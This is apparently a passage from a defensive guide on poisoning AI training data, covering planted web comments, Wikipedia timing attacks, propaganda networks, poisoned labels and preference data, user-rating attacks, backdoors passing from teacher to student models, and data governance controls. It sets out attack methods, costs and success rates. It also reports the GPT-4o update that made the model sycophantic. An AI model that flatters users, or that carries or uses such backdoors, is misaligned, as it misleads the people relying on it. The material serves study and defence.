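Of 35 non-English Wikipedias, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, partly because copying a smaller encyclopedia takes less time and is easier to predict. Developers of models for smaller languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia, because less other text is available.

Carlini and colleagues proposed two changes to how Wikipedia makes its snapshots. Wikipedia could visit articles in random order over 24 hours. If editors took an average of 2.5 hours to notice vandalism, about 90% of articles would then be safe from a single malicious edit. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot back for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. Editors undo about half of all vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the wait would leave a fifth as much in the snapshot. Neither change would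 help against a false statement that editors believe.

Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out, but the paper reports no change to the snapshot process. Wikipedia publishes a complete record of edits, so developers can get much of the protection such a change would provide by waiting a few days after a snapshot appears and removing the edits that have since been reversed.

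### Following a planted comment

Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an openly published training collection. Nearly all the rest come from ordinary websites, many of which let readers comment. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues estimated how likely a comment on such a site is to end up in a training set. They multiplied three probabilities:

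0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The first factor is the chance that a page has a comment section. Graf and colleagues looked for traces of comment software on 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release and found them on 3.4%.

The second is the chance that the comment survives text extraction, in which a program strips out menus, advertising and layout and keeps the main text. To measure this without posting anything, the researchers replaced real comments in stored copies of pages with their own text, then ran the extraction program used for Dolma 3. It kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

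The third factor is the chance that the page then passes Dolma 3's filters for removing poor text. This chance is the product of three pass rates. Simple rules about things like length and repetition let through 28.8% of the pages, a language filter kept the 40.4% of those that were in English, and a program that scores quality accepted 47.1% of what remained.

In pretraining, 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor. The table shows what happens when an attacker who needs that many tries pages at random.

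| Stage | Share that passes | Left of 190,000 pages tried |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | about 6,500 |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | about 4,600 |
| The page passes the simple rules | 28.8% | about 1,300 |
| The page passes the English filter | 40.4% | about 540 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | about 250 |

The attack takes less work than the figure of 190,000 pages suggests, because most of those pages have nowhere to post. An attacker who first finds pages with comment sections would have to place about 6,500 comments. But in a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, only 84,429 accepted posts from people without an account. An attacker who used only pages like these would have to search about 840,000 pages to find enough of them, assuming comments there survive at the same rate.

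The filters remove most of the planted text, but they evaluate whole pages and don't specifically detect poison. About 5.5% of pages with planted comments pass, compared with 7.2% of pages with genuine comments. When Graf and colleagues had a language model revise the comments after each failure, the comments did not survive significantly more often. Whether a comment survives evidently depends mostly on the page around it, so a good article with one malicious comment will usually still be rated as a good article. The English filter removes more than half of the pages it processes, but it offers no protection to a team that wants text in many languages.

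The estimate has several weak points. For ethical reasons, Graf and colleagues posted comments only on websites they had set up, so they did not test the spam filters and moderators that a real campaign would face. They also measured only one set of filters, and the large AI companies may use stricter ones. But an attacker who knows a developer's sources doesn't have to choose pages at random. Openly documented datasets make this easier, though they also help everyone else inspect the data.

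Graf and colleagues found that advertising doesn't work as a way to poison web data, even though an advertiser can pay to put text on thousands of sites whose owners never see it in advance. Common Crawl saves each page as the server sends it, before any of the page's programs have run, so the advertising spaces are still empty. Among more than a million such spaces on 330,567 pages, the researchers found no text advertisements. They then opened 10,000 pages in a real browser to let the advertisements load. Most appeared in sealed frames, which text extraction can't read. About 6% of the spaces contained readable text, but it consisted of Google's automatic topic links and stray program code. Websites use the frames to keep advertisers' code away from their own, so this protection is accidental, and a crawler that read inside the frames would lose it.

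### What the comments did to trained models

Graf and colleagues also trained models on planted comments, with persuasion as the goal instead of a backdoor. Each comment was a short question and answer that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They mixed these comments into the pretraining data of five models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They gave each model 20 new questions and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to the answer favouring the attacker's company than to the same answer with the names swapped.

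The largest clean model preferred the attacker's company 52.5% of the time. When planted comments made up 0.1% of the training tokens, this rose to 71.5%, a shift of 19 points. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on clean examples of chat and safe behaviour, as a developer would before release, and the shift fell to 2.6 points. In the smallest model, the shift only fell from 18.6 points to 7.4.

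Using less poison made surprisingly little difference. At a hundredth of that share, the largest model still shifted by 11.2 points before fine-tuning and 2.3 after. The style of the comments mattered more. Removing the question and answer labels, so that the comments read like ordinary prose, left the effect about as strong before fine-tuning but eliminated it in the largest model after fine-tuning.

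These results are reassuring about attempts to influence brand preferences in large models, at least after this type of fine-tuning, but less so about backdoors, which clean fine-tuning does not reliably remove.

The two halves of the study also differ in scale. The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens. The planted texts averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, so even the smallest poison share tested amounts to about 10,000 comments. At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try nearly 8 million pages to get that many into the training set. A campaign that placed 250 comments would fall far short of the amounts tested on this model.

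The figure of 250 has a similar problem, because Souly and colleagues used poisoned documents more than thirty times as long as these comments. Graf and colleagues did not test whether 250 short comments would plant a backdoor. Their figure of 190,000 is therefore a good estimate of how many attempts it takes to get 250 comments into a training set, but only a rough guide to how many it takes to change a model.

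### Poisoned training and misleading search results

People have begun to try this outside the laboratory. To judge their success, it helps to know whether a chatbot that repeats a planted falsehood got it from its training data or just found it on the web. Many chatbots search the web when a user asks a question and then summarise the pages they find. A false page can mislead such a chatbot within hours, without anyone altering the model. Poisoned training data has no effect until the developer trains a new version.

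News reports often confuse poisoned training data with false content that a chatbot finds through live search. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a fictitious ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating it. That is far too soon for the page to have been used in pretraining, so despite the headline, the chatbots probably found it through live search.

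The same applies to the best-known success of r/poison, a Reddit group. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reports that the group gained 46,000 followers between January and August 2026. Its members posted false reports that Donald Trump had died of rabies, and for a while DuckDuckGo's AI search summary repeated the claim to people who asked. Reddit took no action against the group, which it considers obvious satire.

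A tester can often tell whether a false claim came from a chatbot's training data or its search results by turning off search and asking again. If the claim disappears, it probably came from the search results. A claim about something that happened after training ended can't have come from the training data. The difference matters because a search company can block a misleading page the same day, whereas a developer may have to retrain a poisoned model. Selecting training data carefully doesn't protect a chatbot from misleading pages it finds through search.

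Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, aims to disrupt AI training. According to Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, the project asks website owners to feed AI companies' crawlers code with hidden errors. Its anonymous organisers consider machine intelligence a threat to humanity and say they want to damage it. The security site Red Hot Cyber, citing *The Register*, reports that there are five organisers and that some work for large American AI companies. Other programmers have since joined in, and Docs.rs' *Miasma* describes a separate tool that passes the project's data to crawlers.

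A tool like this is evidence that the campaign has spread, but nobody has shown that the campaign has harmed a model. Landymore thought it too early to tell how many sites would take part or whether companies could filter the material out. Red Hot Cyber reports that the organisers were encouraged by the finding that a small number of documents can poison a model, but that finding applies to backdoors. The damage from faulty code without a trigger should depend on its share of the training data. The campaign would need 3 to 5 million pages to supply even 0.1% of those that Common Crawl adds in a month.

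A company that trains a narrower model is more exposed to poisoning, because a campaign could supply a larger share of its training data. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* makes this point about hospitals and banks, whose systems often learn from smaller datasets and go through fewer checks.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* puts its output at over 3.6 million articles in 2024. Very few people seem to read the sites, and the technology news site The Decoder cites traffic data showing fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of them. Researchers at the American Sunlight Project concluded in February 2025 that the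 network was probably aiming its articles at chatbots, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). They called the tactic "LLM grooming", where LLM stands for large language model.

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network and reported that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their answers. The Alliance for Securing Democracy treats this as proof that the articles had entered the chatbots' training data. But Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) quotes NewsGuard as saying, more carefully, that the network was infiltrating the "retrieved data" of chatbots, which describes search rather than training.

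Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower figure. Working from Britain and Switzerland, they asked four chatbots 13 questions, repeating each to allow for random variation. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% linked to a Pravda site, usually with a warning that the claim was disputed or unverified. Nearly all the links came from narrow questions that matched Pravda stories and that reputable media had not covered. The researchers call these gaps in coverage data voids, and argue that chatbots use poor sources there because they find nothing better.

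Part of the difference comes from the methods. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full list of questions, choosing obscure ones, and failing to separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that identified it as disinformation. Their own study is small, and they collected all the answers on one day. They also included eight questions on broader or newly chosen claims, so the two percentages don't measure the same thing.

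Neither percentage shows whether the network has poisoned a model. Alyukov and colleagues reason that if it had, its sites would appear in answers to all kinds of questions. This is the weakest step in their argument, because poison on a narrow subject should mainly affect answers on that subject, and a subject with few reliable pages is the easiest to poison. The chatbots gave only real web addresses, which is better evidence for their view because it suggests that they were using live search results.

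The two explanations can also both be true, because a network that publishes millions of articles can fill a data void on purpose. An article in Lawfare attributes some chatbot errors to data voids and others to deliberate attempts at corruption. The tests are evidence that Pravda pages sometimes reach chatbots through search. Showing more than that would require testing the same models without search or inspecting their training data.

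A developer can exclude a known propaganda network before the dispute is settled, because leaving it out has almost no downside. TildeOpen's developers blocked the network's domains and filtered their Russian-language data by topic. A blocklist only covers domains that somebody has already discovered, and new ones are cheap to register.

### Choosing controls

Each available control addresses a different point in a web page's lifetime, so a team has to know which points matter for its own data.

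| Control | What it stops | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed snapshot: download once and train only from that copy | Changes made after the download | Poison already on the page | Storage, legal duties towards the people whose work it contains, and data that goes out of date |
| Checksums from the dataset's publisher | Changes made after the publisher's check | Poison that the publisher failed to notice, or a dishonest publisher | Every picture or page that changed for harmless reasons |
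| Delayed snapshot | Edits that moderators reverse during the wait | Edits that nobody questions, and sites without moderators | Some freshness, and the effort of applying corrections |
| Separate treatment of user comments | Most text from passing visitors | Text from the site's owner, and comments that the software fails to recognise | Useful conversation, and a more complicated extraction program |
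| Comparison across crawls | Text that appears suddenly on an old page | Poison present in both crawls, and new pages | Processing two crawls and sorting through many harmless changes |

Fixed snapshots and checksums both guarantee that data has stayed the same, which is useful only if it was good to begin with. A fixed snapshot is better for a team that can afford the storage, because checksums would reject a picture that the website had merely resized. Publishers have avoided distributing such copies mainly for legal reasons, so a company that keeps one should get legal advice. The same checksums can later detect changes made to the stored copy inside the organisation.

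For text, Graf and colleagues recommend treating comments differently from the article above them. A team can remove the comments or filter them more strictly. It can also give less weight to pages that let anyone post without an account. Removing all user contributions would discard a great deal of natural, informal writing from discussion sites. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that AI companies are prepared to accept some poison from Reddit to get this kind of writing. Comments under news articles and old blog posts are probably less useful, so a team could start by dropping those.

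They also suggest comparing crawls. Web pages change constantly, so a team that investigates every change will get many false alarms. A more practical version is to hold back new comments until they have appeared in two crawls some weeks apart. This works like a delayed snapshot for the rest of the web, giving site owners time to delete spam, but it won't help on abandoned sites.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training, mainly to improve quality. Graf and colleagues found that planted gibberish survived this rewriting in about 1% of documents, a nonsense trigger word in about 7%, and a fluent false claim in 65%. Rewriting therefore gives some protection against crude backdoors but little against propaganda.

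Even with these controls, a team still has to decide which sites to trust. Carlini and colleagues see no satisfactory way to do this for Common Crawl as a whole, because there is no trusted original to compare it with and no moderator to rely on. They suggest accepting a caption for a picture only if many websites agree on it. That could fail against something like the Pravda network, whose 150 sites carry the same stories. A team that uses agreement as a test should count independent owners instead of domains, which is harder to automate.

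How closely a team can vet its web data depends largely on how much it has. A company that fine-tunes a model on 5,000 web pages can name the sites, download the pages once, have someone look through them, and use statistical screening as a second check. A developer with billions of pages has to rely on rules, and one of the simplest is a limit on how much any single domain can contribute. The $60 estimate assumes that the attacker first buys the domains with the most images per dollar. A limit of, say, 100 images per domain would make those domains far less useful and force the attacker to buy many more. It would also exclude most pictures from large, legitimate photo sites, so the team would have to review those sites individually and exempt the ones it trusts.

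## Judging labels, user feedback and machine-generated data

Developers also train on data produced for them: labels from annotators, ratings from users, and text written by other models. They often check this data less closely than web pages because it comes from a contractor or their own product. But a developer can hire a labelling company without knowing who the annotators are, and almost anyone can open an account and rate a chatbot's answers.

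### How wrong labels affect a model

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 photographs of horses, and careless annotators have labelled 50 of them "dog" more or less at random. The usual loss is lowest when the model gives "horse" a probability of about 95%, so its top answer is still right. Now suppose that only 60 of the horses are white, and that all 50 wrong labels are on those. The model will learn to call white horses dogs. The labels are 95% correct in both cases, but an attacker can target one kind of image by concentrating the wrong labels on it.

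Getting hired as an annotator may not be difficult. Futurism reports that Scale AI, a large labelling company, was overrun by "spammers" doing bogus work while Google was its client, and blames poor vetting. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes publicly accessible spreadsheets in which the company had marked some contractors as "cheating". These people apparently wanted pay for little work, so their errors were probably scattered, but an attacker could have been hired the same way.

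### What a majority vote protects

Many teams give each item to three annotators and keep the majority label. Suppose 5% of annotators are hostile and all give the same wrong label, the rest are always right, and the platform assigns items at random. A single label is then hostile 5% of the time. To win a vote of three, hostile annotators need at least two of the votes:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007, or 0.7%

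In a set of 100,000 items, the vote of three cuts the number of wrong labels from 5,000 to about 725. A vote of five would cut it to about 116. Honest mistakes make the vote less effective, because one hostile annotator and one mistaken honest annotator can outvote the third. If honest annotators choosing between two labels are wrong 10% of the time, a vote of three gets 2.8% of items wrong without hostile annotators and 5.7% with them.

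Random assignment provides much of this protection because it spreads the 725 wrong labels over every subject, where correct labels heavily outnumber them. If annotators can choose their own items, two hostile accounts that pick the same 250 items win the vote on every one. Using five votes per item only raises the number of hostile accounts needed to three.

One person can run all of those accounts. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing*, a 2022 survey, describes large numbers of fake workers as a common kind of fraud. In one defence the survey covers, the platform groups accounts that behave alike and exposes the fake groups with control questions, whose answers it already knows.

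Some platforms give more weight to annotators who seem reliable, with mixed results. *Confident in the Crowd* (2021) tested several methods on a pool of 40 ordinary workers and five experts, to which it added as many as 40 saboteurs. Two methods based on probability stayed accurate until saboteurs made up about 35% of the pool, but a weighted vote did worse than a simple one once saboteurs reached about 30%.

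*Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021) found much greater damage from fewer attackers. Ten workers rated the sentiment of each document from −100 to 100, and a program combined the ratings. When 10% of workers were malicious, the average error reached 94 points. One false rating in ten can move an unweighted average by at most 20 points, so the program probably gave the attackers' ratings a high weight. The attackers had chosen their ratings to exploit the weighting formula, which ordinary saboteurs may not do.

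A developer buying labels should ask who decides which annotator gets which item, how many people label each one, and how the supplier checks that two accounts belong to two people. It should also ask for the individual votes, because collusion doesn't show in the final labels. With 1,000 annotators, 100,000 items and three randomly assigned votes per item, any two annotators should share fewer than one item on average. If two annotators share 50 items and repeatedly outvote the third person, the developer should investigate them.

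Control questions help only if they cover the subject under attack. If an annotator lies about a subject that makes up 1% of the items, 20 randomly chosen control questions have only an 18% chance of including it. The team should therefore write extra control questions about the labels an attacker would most want to change.

### Training on human preferences

Chatbot developers also use human judgements in reinforcement learning from human feedback. An annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The loss for one pair is

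log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen))

and it is small when the chosen answer scores much higher than the rejected one. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A bad choice by an annotator can therefore affect the scores of many answers that the annotator never saw.

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated an annotator who adds a trigger word to some prompts and always picks the more harmful answer. Before the attack, their smaller, 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the harmless answer higher in 73% of test pairs. After they poisoned 212 comparisons, or 0.5% of the data, it did so in about 75% of pairs without the trigger and 43% of pairs with it.

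The finished chatbot was harder to poison. The backdoor appeared only when about 5% of the comparisons (roughly 2,100) were poisoned, though 3% was enough if the final stage of training ran twice as long or the attacker kept to one harmful topic. In that final stage, the chatbot writes its own answers and the reward model judges them, so the attacker doesn't directly control the answers or the judgments.

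Rando and Tramèr thought that poisoning 5% of the comparisons might be impractical for a real attacker. Whether it is depends on how the developer organises the work. In the public Anthropic dataset they used, a single annotator wrote each prompt and judged both answers. If 5% of the annotators were hostile and did an equal share of the work, 5% of the comparisons would be poisoned, with nobody to outvote them. Rando and Tramèr suggest having one person write the prompt and another judge the answers. Randomly assigning several judges to each comparison would also restore the protection of a majority vote.

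Many developers now skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on pairs of answers, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested DPO with 10% of the pairs poisoned. The models learned to prefer the attacker's answer in nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but this preference carried over only partly to what they wrote for new prompts. This may be because DPO makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other one, without necessarily making it likely overall. A tester should therefore examine what the chatbot writes as well as which answers it prefers.

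An insider can also change stored choices. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) shows that, in a simplified version of DPO, flipping one choice changes the training adjustment by a fixed amount, whatever the model's current parameters. An attacker could therefore work out in advance which few choices to flip, and a small random check would probably miss them.

### Ratings from the public

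Many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and some developers train on the results. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes how a user can teach a model false statements through these ratings, even though users can't normally write the answers they rate. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true and a false statement, and gives a thumbs-up only when it picks the false one. This leaves a false answer in the developer's logs, written by the model and approved by a user.

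They tested the attack on models with about 7 billion parameters. In the main experiments, 200 of 2,000 ratings were poisoned.

| What the attacker wanted | Multiple-choice questions | Open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in an invented animal | False answer rose from 5% to as much as 65% | Model returned to its original answer |
| False financial news | False answer rose from 34% to 81% | Model returned to its original answer |
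| Insecure program code | Insecure choice rose to 53% | Insecure code in 60% of solutions |

The false-news and invented-animal attacks mostly failed in the open-ended test, which is closer to real use. Even with 5,000 of 10,000 ratings poisoned, the false content appeared in only 16% of answers, compared with 93% when the researchers put false answers directly into the training data, as an insider could. An attacker who can only rate answers is therefore at a real disadvantage. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the code attack worked better because the model had already learned the insecure pattern, so the ratings only had to make it more likely.

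The results also depended on the training method. With DPO, the rates for the invented animal were 11% in multiple-choice questions and 5% in open-ended ones. Adding more clean ratings gave little protection. In the news experiment, 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 clean ones still produced the false answer 73% of the time in multiple-choice questions. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so that kind of test would not have revealed the attack.

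User ratings can change how a commercial model behaves even when nobody is attacking it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users and encourage their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. The standard test results looked good, and users in a small trial liked the updated model. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and began withdrawing it three days later.

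### What happened to Tay and Gmail

Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that became offensive within a day in 2016, is probably the most famous case of users corrupting a model. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, a company spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". The article reports that Tay began by parroting users and later produced offensive posts of its own. Tay clearly shows what happens when public input reaches a product unchecked, but it is weaker evidence about poisoning, because parroting requires no training and the article doesn't establish how much of the later behaviour came from changes to the model.

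The Gmail case is better documented as an attempt to change a model. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) draws on experience at Google to describe spammers who reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam" so that the filter would learn to accept them. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not report that any of them succeeded.

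Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute, or giving less weight to each further report from the same user. The team should also run the old and new models on the same traffic before release, and require the new one to pass a test on a fixed set of normal and malicious examples. These measures would suit chatbot ratings too.

A company that buys or licenses a chatbot should ask whether public ratings go into training, how much one person can contribute, and whether the developer sees the whole conversation behind each rating. In the attack by Hillel and colleagues, the false statement appears in the user's message before the model repeats it, so a developer could set aside approved answers that mostly copy the prompt. Another warning sign is a burst of approval from new or closely linked accounts for one unusual claim. After training, the team should compare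 the old and new models and look for a change on one narrow subject.

### Training on another model's output

Text from an existing model is cheaper than text from people, and a developer can generate as much as it needs. OpenAI says it fine-tunes its models on ideal answers written by people or by existing models. Developers also use distillation, in which a strong model, the teacher, is used to train a smaller or cheaper one, the student. The student may learn from the teacher's text alone or from the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next token, which contain more information.

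A student model can also pick up habits from its teacher that don't appear in the training text. Cloud and co-workers reported this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They instructed a teacher model to love cats and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. Asked for its favourite animal, this student named cats more often than it had before fine-tuning.

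The explanation for this depends on the two models starting from the same parameters, as Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, describe. A simplified calculation shows why. Let Δ be the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its habit, and let J be the matrix that converts a small parameter change into a change in the model's output on the number lists. The teacher's output then differs from the original model's by JΔ. If the student takes one small step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

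Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|²

which cannot be negative. Imitating the teacher on any subject therefore moves the student partly in the teacher's direction, or at worst not at all. If the student comes from a different base model, its J is different and the guarantee disappears. Even with a shared base, the movement may be too small for the habit to appear.

A backdoor can pass from teacher to student in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. They then trained students on the teacher's probabilities for about 90,000 number lists it had generated, which contained no names and no French. The students answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with women's names and to none with men's names. A student that saw only the numbers needed 4.5 million lists to reach its peak of 17%, and fell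 to 8.5% by the end of training. Someone who buys only a teacher's text, without its probabilities, is therefore less exposed, at least to this backdoor.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it fragile. In one of their experiments, a student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with the standing instructions used in training, but in only 13% when tested with none. The original model mentioned them in 9%. The effect also disappeared when they trained all of the model's parameters instead of a small added set. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all parameters, in a much smaller model, so doing this is not a dependable defence. Dubiński and colleagues say they have not established how much any of this matters in commercial training.

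The evidence that a shared base matters is stronger. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen, two unrelated model families, for any of three animals. Tang and colleagues detected some transfer between different models, but it was usually much weaker. In the runs where a student clearly picked up the habit, the typical increase was 35 percentage points when the models were identical, and 0.8 points when they shared a design but had started from different parameters and seen their training data in a different order.

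Reading machine-generated data can therefore give a reason to reject it, but cannot show that it is safe. A person checking those number lists would have found nothing wrong with any of them. Statistical checks may reveal more in some cases. Tang and colleagues generated new lists that matched the teacher's only in how often each number appeared. These lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect in one family of small models, but only 5% to 36% in another.

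A buyer should ask which model wrote the data, which base model it came from, what further training it had, and what instructions it was following. If that model and the buyer's share a base model, the safest choice is to have a model from another family write the data. The buyer can instead fine-tune one copy of its own model on the supplied data and another on the original base model's answers to the same prompts. If the two copies then behave differently on a subject unrelated to the data, that is a sign of a problem, but a test will only find the difference if it covers that subject.

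## Keeping records of and control over the data you hold

A supplier's answers about who labelled its data, or which model wrote it, are of little use a year later if nobody has stored them with the data. Data governance means the rules, records and responsibilities that control who may add, change and use data. Organisations often adopt it for privacy or quality reasons, but it is also a security measure, because without it a team can't tell what its model learned from or whether someone altered the data.

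According to Banerjee and Aarne's *AI Integrity* (2026), a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories in 2025. They report that DeepSeek used these repositories to train its R1 model, and that users could then get around the model's safety restrictions. The developer can check whether the repositories were in the training set, and when it downloaded them, only if it kept a record.

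Techzine reports that the security vendor Thales found that only 34% of organisations know where all their data is. The figure covers all kinds of data, but training data is probably no easier to track, because teams copy and recombine it so often.

### The procedure, in order

The company from earlier that fine-tunes a support chatbot on past conversations might also train the chatbot on the company's product manuals and on posts from a public help forum that someone else runs.

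Record-keeping should start with an inventory that has one entry for each dataset. Each entry gives the dataset's source, the date of download or purchase, the number of samples, the location of every copy and the projects that use it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording a stable address and a time for each item of web text, and the model that wrote any machine-generated text. The inventory should also cover files that staff may not think of as datasets, such as the control questions for annotators and the examples used to train a filter.

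Each entry needs a named owner, who decides whether the data may go into training. The owner should be a person rather than a department, so that there is someone to ask if, for example, 3,000 new samples appear.

Least-privilege access means that people and programs have only the permissions they need for their work. The program that downloads forum posts can add files to one folder but can't access the manuals. The training program can read data but not change it, and data scientists experiment on copies.

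When a dataset is complete, the team computes a checksum for every file and lists them. Anyone who can replace a file may be able to replace the list too, so the owner adds a digital signature, a code computed from the list with a secret key. Anybody can verify the signature with the matching public key, but only the holder of the secret key can produce a new one. The check has to run just before training starts, on the copy that the training program will read. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and its partners, advises aborting the run if the check fails and then auditing the whole database.

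As with web downloads, a valid checksum shows that a file has not changed since the checksum was made, but the file may already have been poisoned by then. *TAIBOM* (2025), a proposal for signed and versioned records of an AI system's components, lists hash checks under "Data Poisoning Detection", although these checks detect only tampering with a stored dataset.

Versioned storage keeps the old copy whenever a file changes. Append-only storage also stops people from deleting or overwriting old copies. Some devices enforce this physically by accepting only one write to each location. Software can instead make changes to a log detectable by chaining checksums. If eᵢ is the i-th entry in the log and H is the checksum function, the log also stores

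hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Each code depends on the one before it, so altering entry 12 changes h₁₂ and every later code. An administrator who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so the team should regularly give the latest code to someone outside that administrator's control, such as an auditor. The NSA recommends storing every lasting change to a sample as a new entry, even if the change is only cropping a picture. It accepts that organisations may have to delete old material, but the log can still record what they deleted and why.

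Between download and training, programs filter, reformat and sometimes rewrite the data. For each step, the team records the program's version and settings, the checksums of the input and output, and which output sample came from which original. When a program removes duplicates, the record should list every source of the copy it keeps. If a paragraph appears on both the forum and a news site but the record lists only the news site, a later search for forum text will miss it.

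Finally, a second person approves each change before it reaches training. Reviewers need to see what differs from the previous version, because rereading 50,000 conversations to find 200 new ones is impractical. They should also review changes to the filters. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack in which someone replaces the filter with a less accurate one and leaves the data unchanged. They suggest planting known malicious samples that a working filter should catch. The team must keep any that the filter misses out of the training set.

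| Step | Route it closes | Route it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Datasets that someone adds to training without approval | Poison in an approved source |
| Named owner | Data that gets in because everyone assumed somebody else had checked it | An owner who is careless, deceived or hostile |
| Least-privilege access | Changes by most staff and contractors, or by anyone who steals their passwords | Changes by the few people with write access, and anything outsiders post at the source |
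| Checksums and signatures | Changes to files after signing | Poison already present at signing, and theft of the secret key |
| Append-only storage | Quiet rewriting or deletion of earlier versions | New poisoned entries, which it preserves like any others |
| Record of transformations | Tampering during cleaning, if someone repeats the recorded steps and compares the results | A recorded step that is itself harmful, such as a bad filter |
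| Review of changes | An insider acting alone | Two insiders acting together, and samples that look normal to a reader |

Poison that looks ordinary and comes from an approved source can pass all seven steps. *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025) likewise finds that established security practices cover many of the risks to AI data, but access controls and encryption don't adequately address poisoned training data.

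The steps also take time, and Banerjee and Aarne say that many such measures slow developers enough to discourage adoption. The burden is modest for a company with 50,000 conversations, because the version-control software its programmers already use can do much of what the steps require.

### A tracing drill

A team can test its records by pretending that a source has turned out to be hostile and trying to list everything its data went into. Suppose the forum's operator tells the company on 9 June that attackers took over several old accounts on 14 February and have been posting doctored answers since. The company downloads the forum on the first of each month.

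The inventory lists six snapshots of the forum downloaded this year. The four from March, April, May and June are suspect because they came after the takeover. A fifth suspect collection is the set of technical questions the company bought in April, since the supplier's list of sources includes the same forum.

**Documents.** By 1 May the stolen accounts had written 310 posts. According to the record of transformations, the filters rejected 90 and the other 220 entered the training set the company built in May. Of these 220, 40 are filed under the supplier's name, because the program that removed duplicates kept the supplier's copy. A language model had rewritten another 70 as questions and answers, so a search for the original wording would not find them. An earlier training set, built in March, contains 45 of the posts.

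All three of the company's training runs are affected. The company trained one chatbot on the March set and another on the May set. In April it trained the March chatbot further, using only its own conversations. The April data was clean, but the run started from a suspect model, and later training on good data does not reliably remove a backdoor.

**Derived models.** The three runs produced three chatbots. The company's phone app also uses a small model trained on the May chatbot's answers. Searching the training sets for forum posts would have found only two of these four models.

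The company should examine the May chatbot and the phone model first. Souly and colleagues needed 50 to 90 samples to plant a simple behaviour in GPT-3.5, and the May set contains 220. The March set contains only 45, but 20 were enough at a different learning rate, so the company can't rule out a planted behaviour in the March chatbot from the count alone.

If a record is missing, the company has to suspect far more or, worse, may overlook something.

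| Missing record | What happens to the search |
|---|---|
| Download dates | The team can't clear the January and February snapshots, or anything trained on them |
| The supplier's list of sources | The team doesn't learn that the purchased set contains the forum |
| The account behind each post | Every forum post becomes suspect |
| The link from each sample to its original | The team misses the 70 rewritten posts, or has to discard everything the language model rewrote |
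| The training set used in each run | Every run since February becomes suspect |
| The model each new model started from or learned from | The team misses the April chatbot and the phone model |

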